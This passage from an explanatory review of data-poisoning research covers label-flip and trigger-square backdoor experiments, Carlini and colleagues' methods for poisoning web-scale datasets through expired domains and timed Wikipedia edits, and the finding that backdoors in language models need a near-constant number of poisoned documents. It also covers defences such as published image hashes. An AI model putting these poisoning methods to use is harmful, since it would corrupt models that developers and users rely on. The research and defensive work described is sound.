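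These attacks were weak because Khan and Abusaqer flipped labels at random, whereas a deliberate attacker would choose the most harmful flips. Their experiment also used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so the forest's loss of 0.8 points amounts to 15 images. In Bhargava and Stamp's malware test, a random forest lost accuracy steadily as random flips increased, so the stability seen here may not carry over to other data.

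The backdoor was just as simple but far more effective. Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelled those images as class 0. With 5 percent poison, each of the three classifiers assigned at least 96.7 percent of test images with the square to class 0. Across all backdoor tests, accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.2 points on MNIST and 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. The square is easy to learn because that corner is nearly always black in images of digits. A person looking through the training images would probably notice the square, but checking only the classifier's accuracy would not reveal it.

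### Can an outsider poison a web-scale data set?

All of these experiments start with poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could put it there. Many large image data sets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the domain name in an address expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at that address.

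Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of each of the ten data sets they examined. Older data sets were generally cheaper to poison because more of their domains had expired. In a talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini reports having bought expired domains.

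Earlier research had shown that poisoning 0.01 percent of such data can be enough for a targeted attack or a backdoor. But in that work the attacker controlled both the images and the captions, while the owner of an expired domain controls only the images.

For text, the paper describes an attack on copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia saves its articles for public download in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is saved can get false text into the copy, where it stays after editors correct the live page.

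Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten image data sets, and six adopted the recommended check. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does, and the user's software checks the downloaded file against it. The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website resized them. The researchers also warned Wikipedia and suggested saving articles in random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse them.

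### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (pieces of text). A fixed number of documents makes up a share about 43 times smaller in the largest of these training sets than in the smallest. Researchers usually state a poisoning budget as a percentage, which wrongly suggests that adding clean data makes this attack harder. The attacker still has to write and place about the same number of documents.

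### Is the threat overrated or under-measured?

In a 2020 survey of 28 organisations by Kumar and colleagues (cited by Schwarzschild's team), respondents worried more about data poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. The survey is small and measures concern, not how often attacks happen.

The scarcity of known attacks is a reason to doubt that poisoning does much damage in practice. In the slides for a 2023 talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini points out that there had been about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but "almost no 'real' attacks". Carlini explains that researchers often study an attack's potential impact without asking whether anyone could carry it out. The $60 estimate was meant to address that question, so Carlini is not dismissing the danger.

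The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes existing metrics and tools as often too crude to capture the subtle effects of poisoning, and calls for standard benchmarks. In Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor attacks, for example, accuracy hardly changed even though the attack nearly always worked.

The lack of known attacks is better evidence about indiscriminate poisoning than about backdoors, because a large fall in accuracy is hard to miss, while a victim may never discover a backdoor. Even for indiscriminate poisoning, a small loss of accuracy in a test can mean that the search for attacks was poor, as the improvement between Lu's two attacks showed. The digits 1 and 7 are an exception, because Steinhardt's team proved that no attack can do much damage there if the filters use the true class centres.
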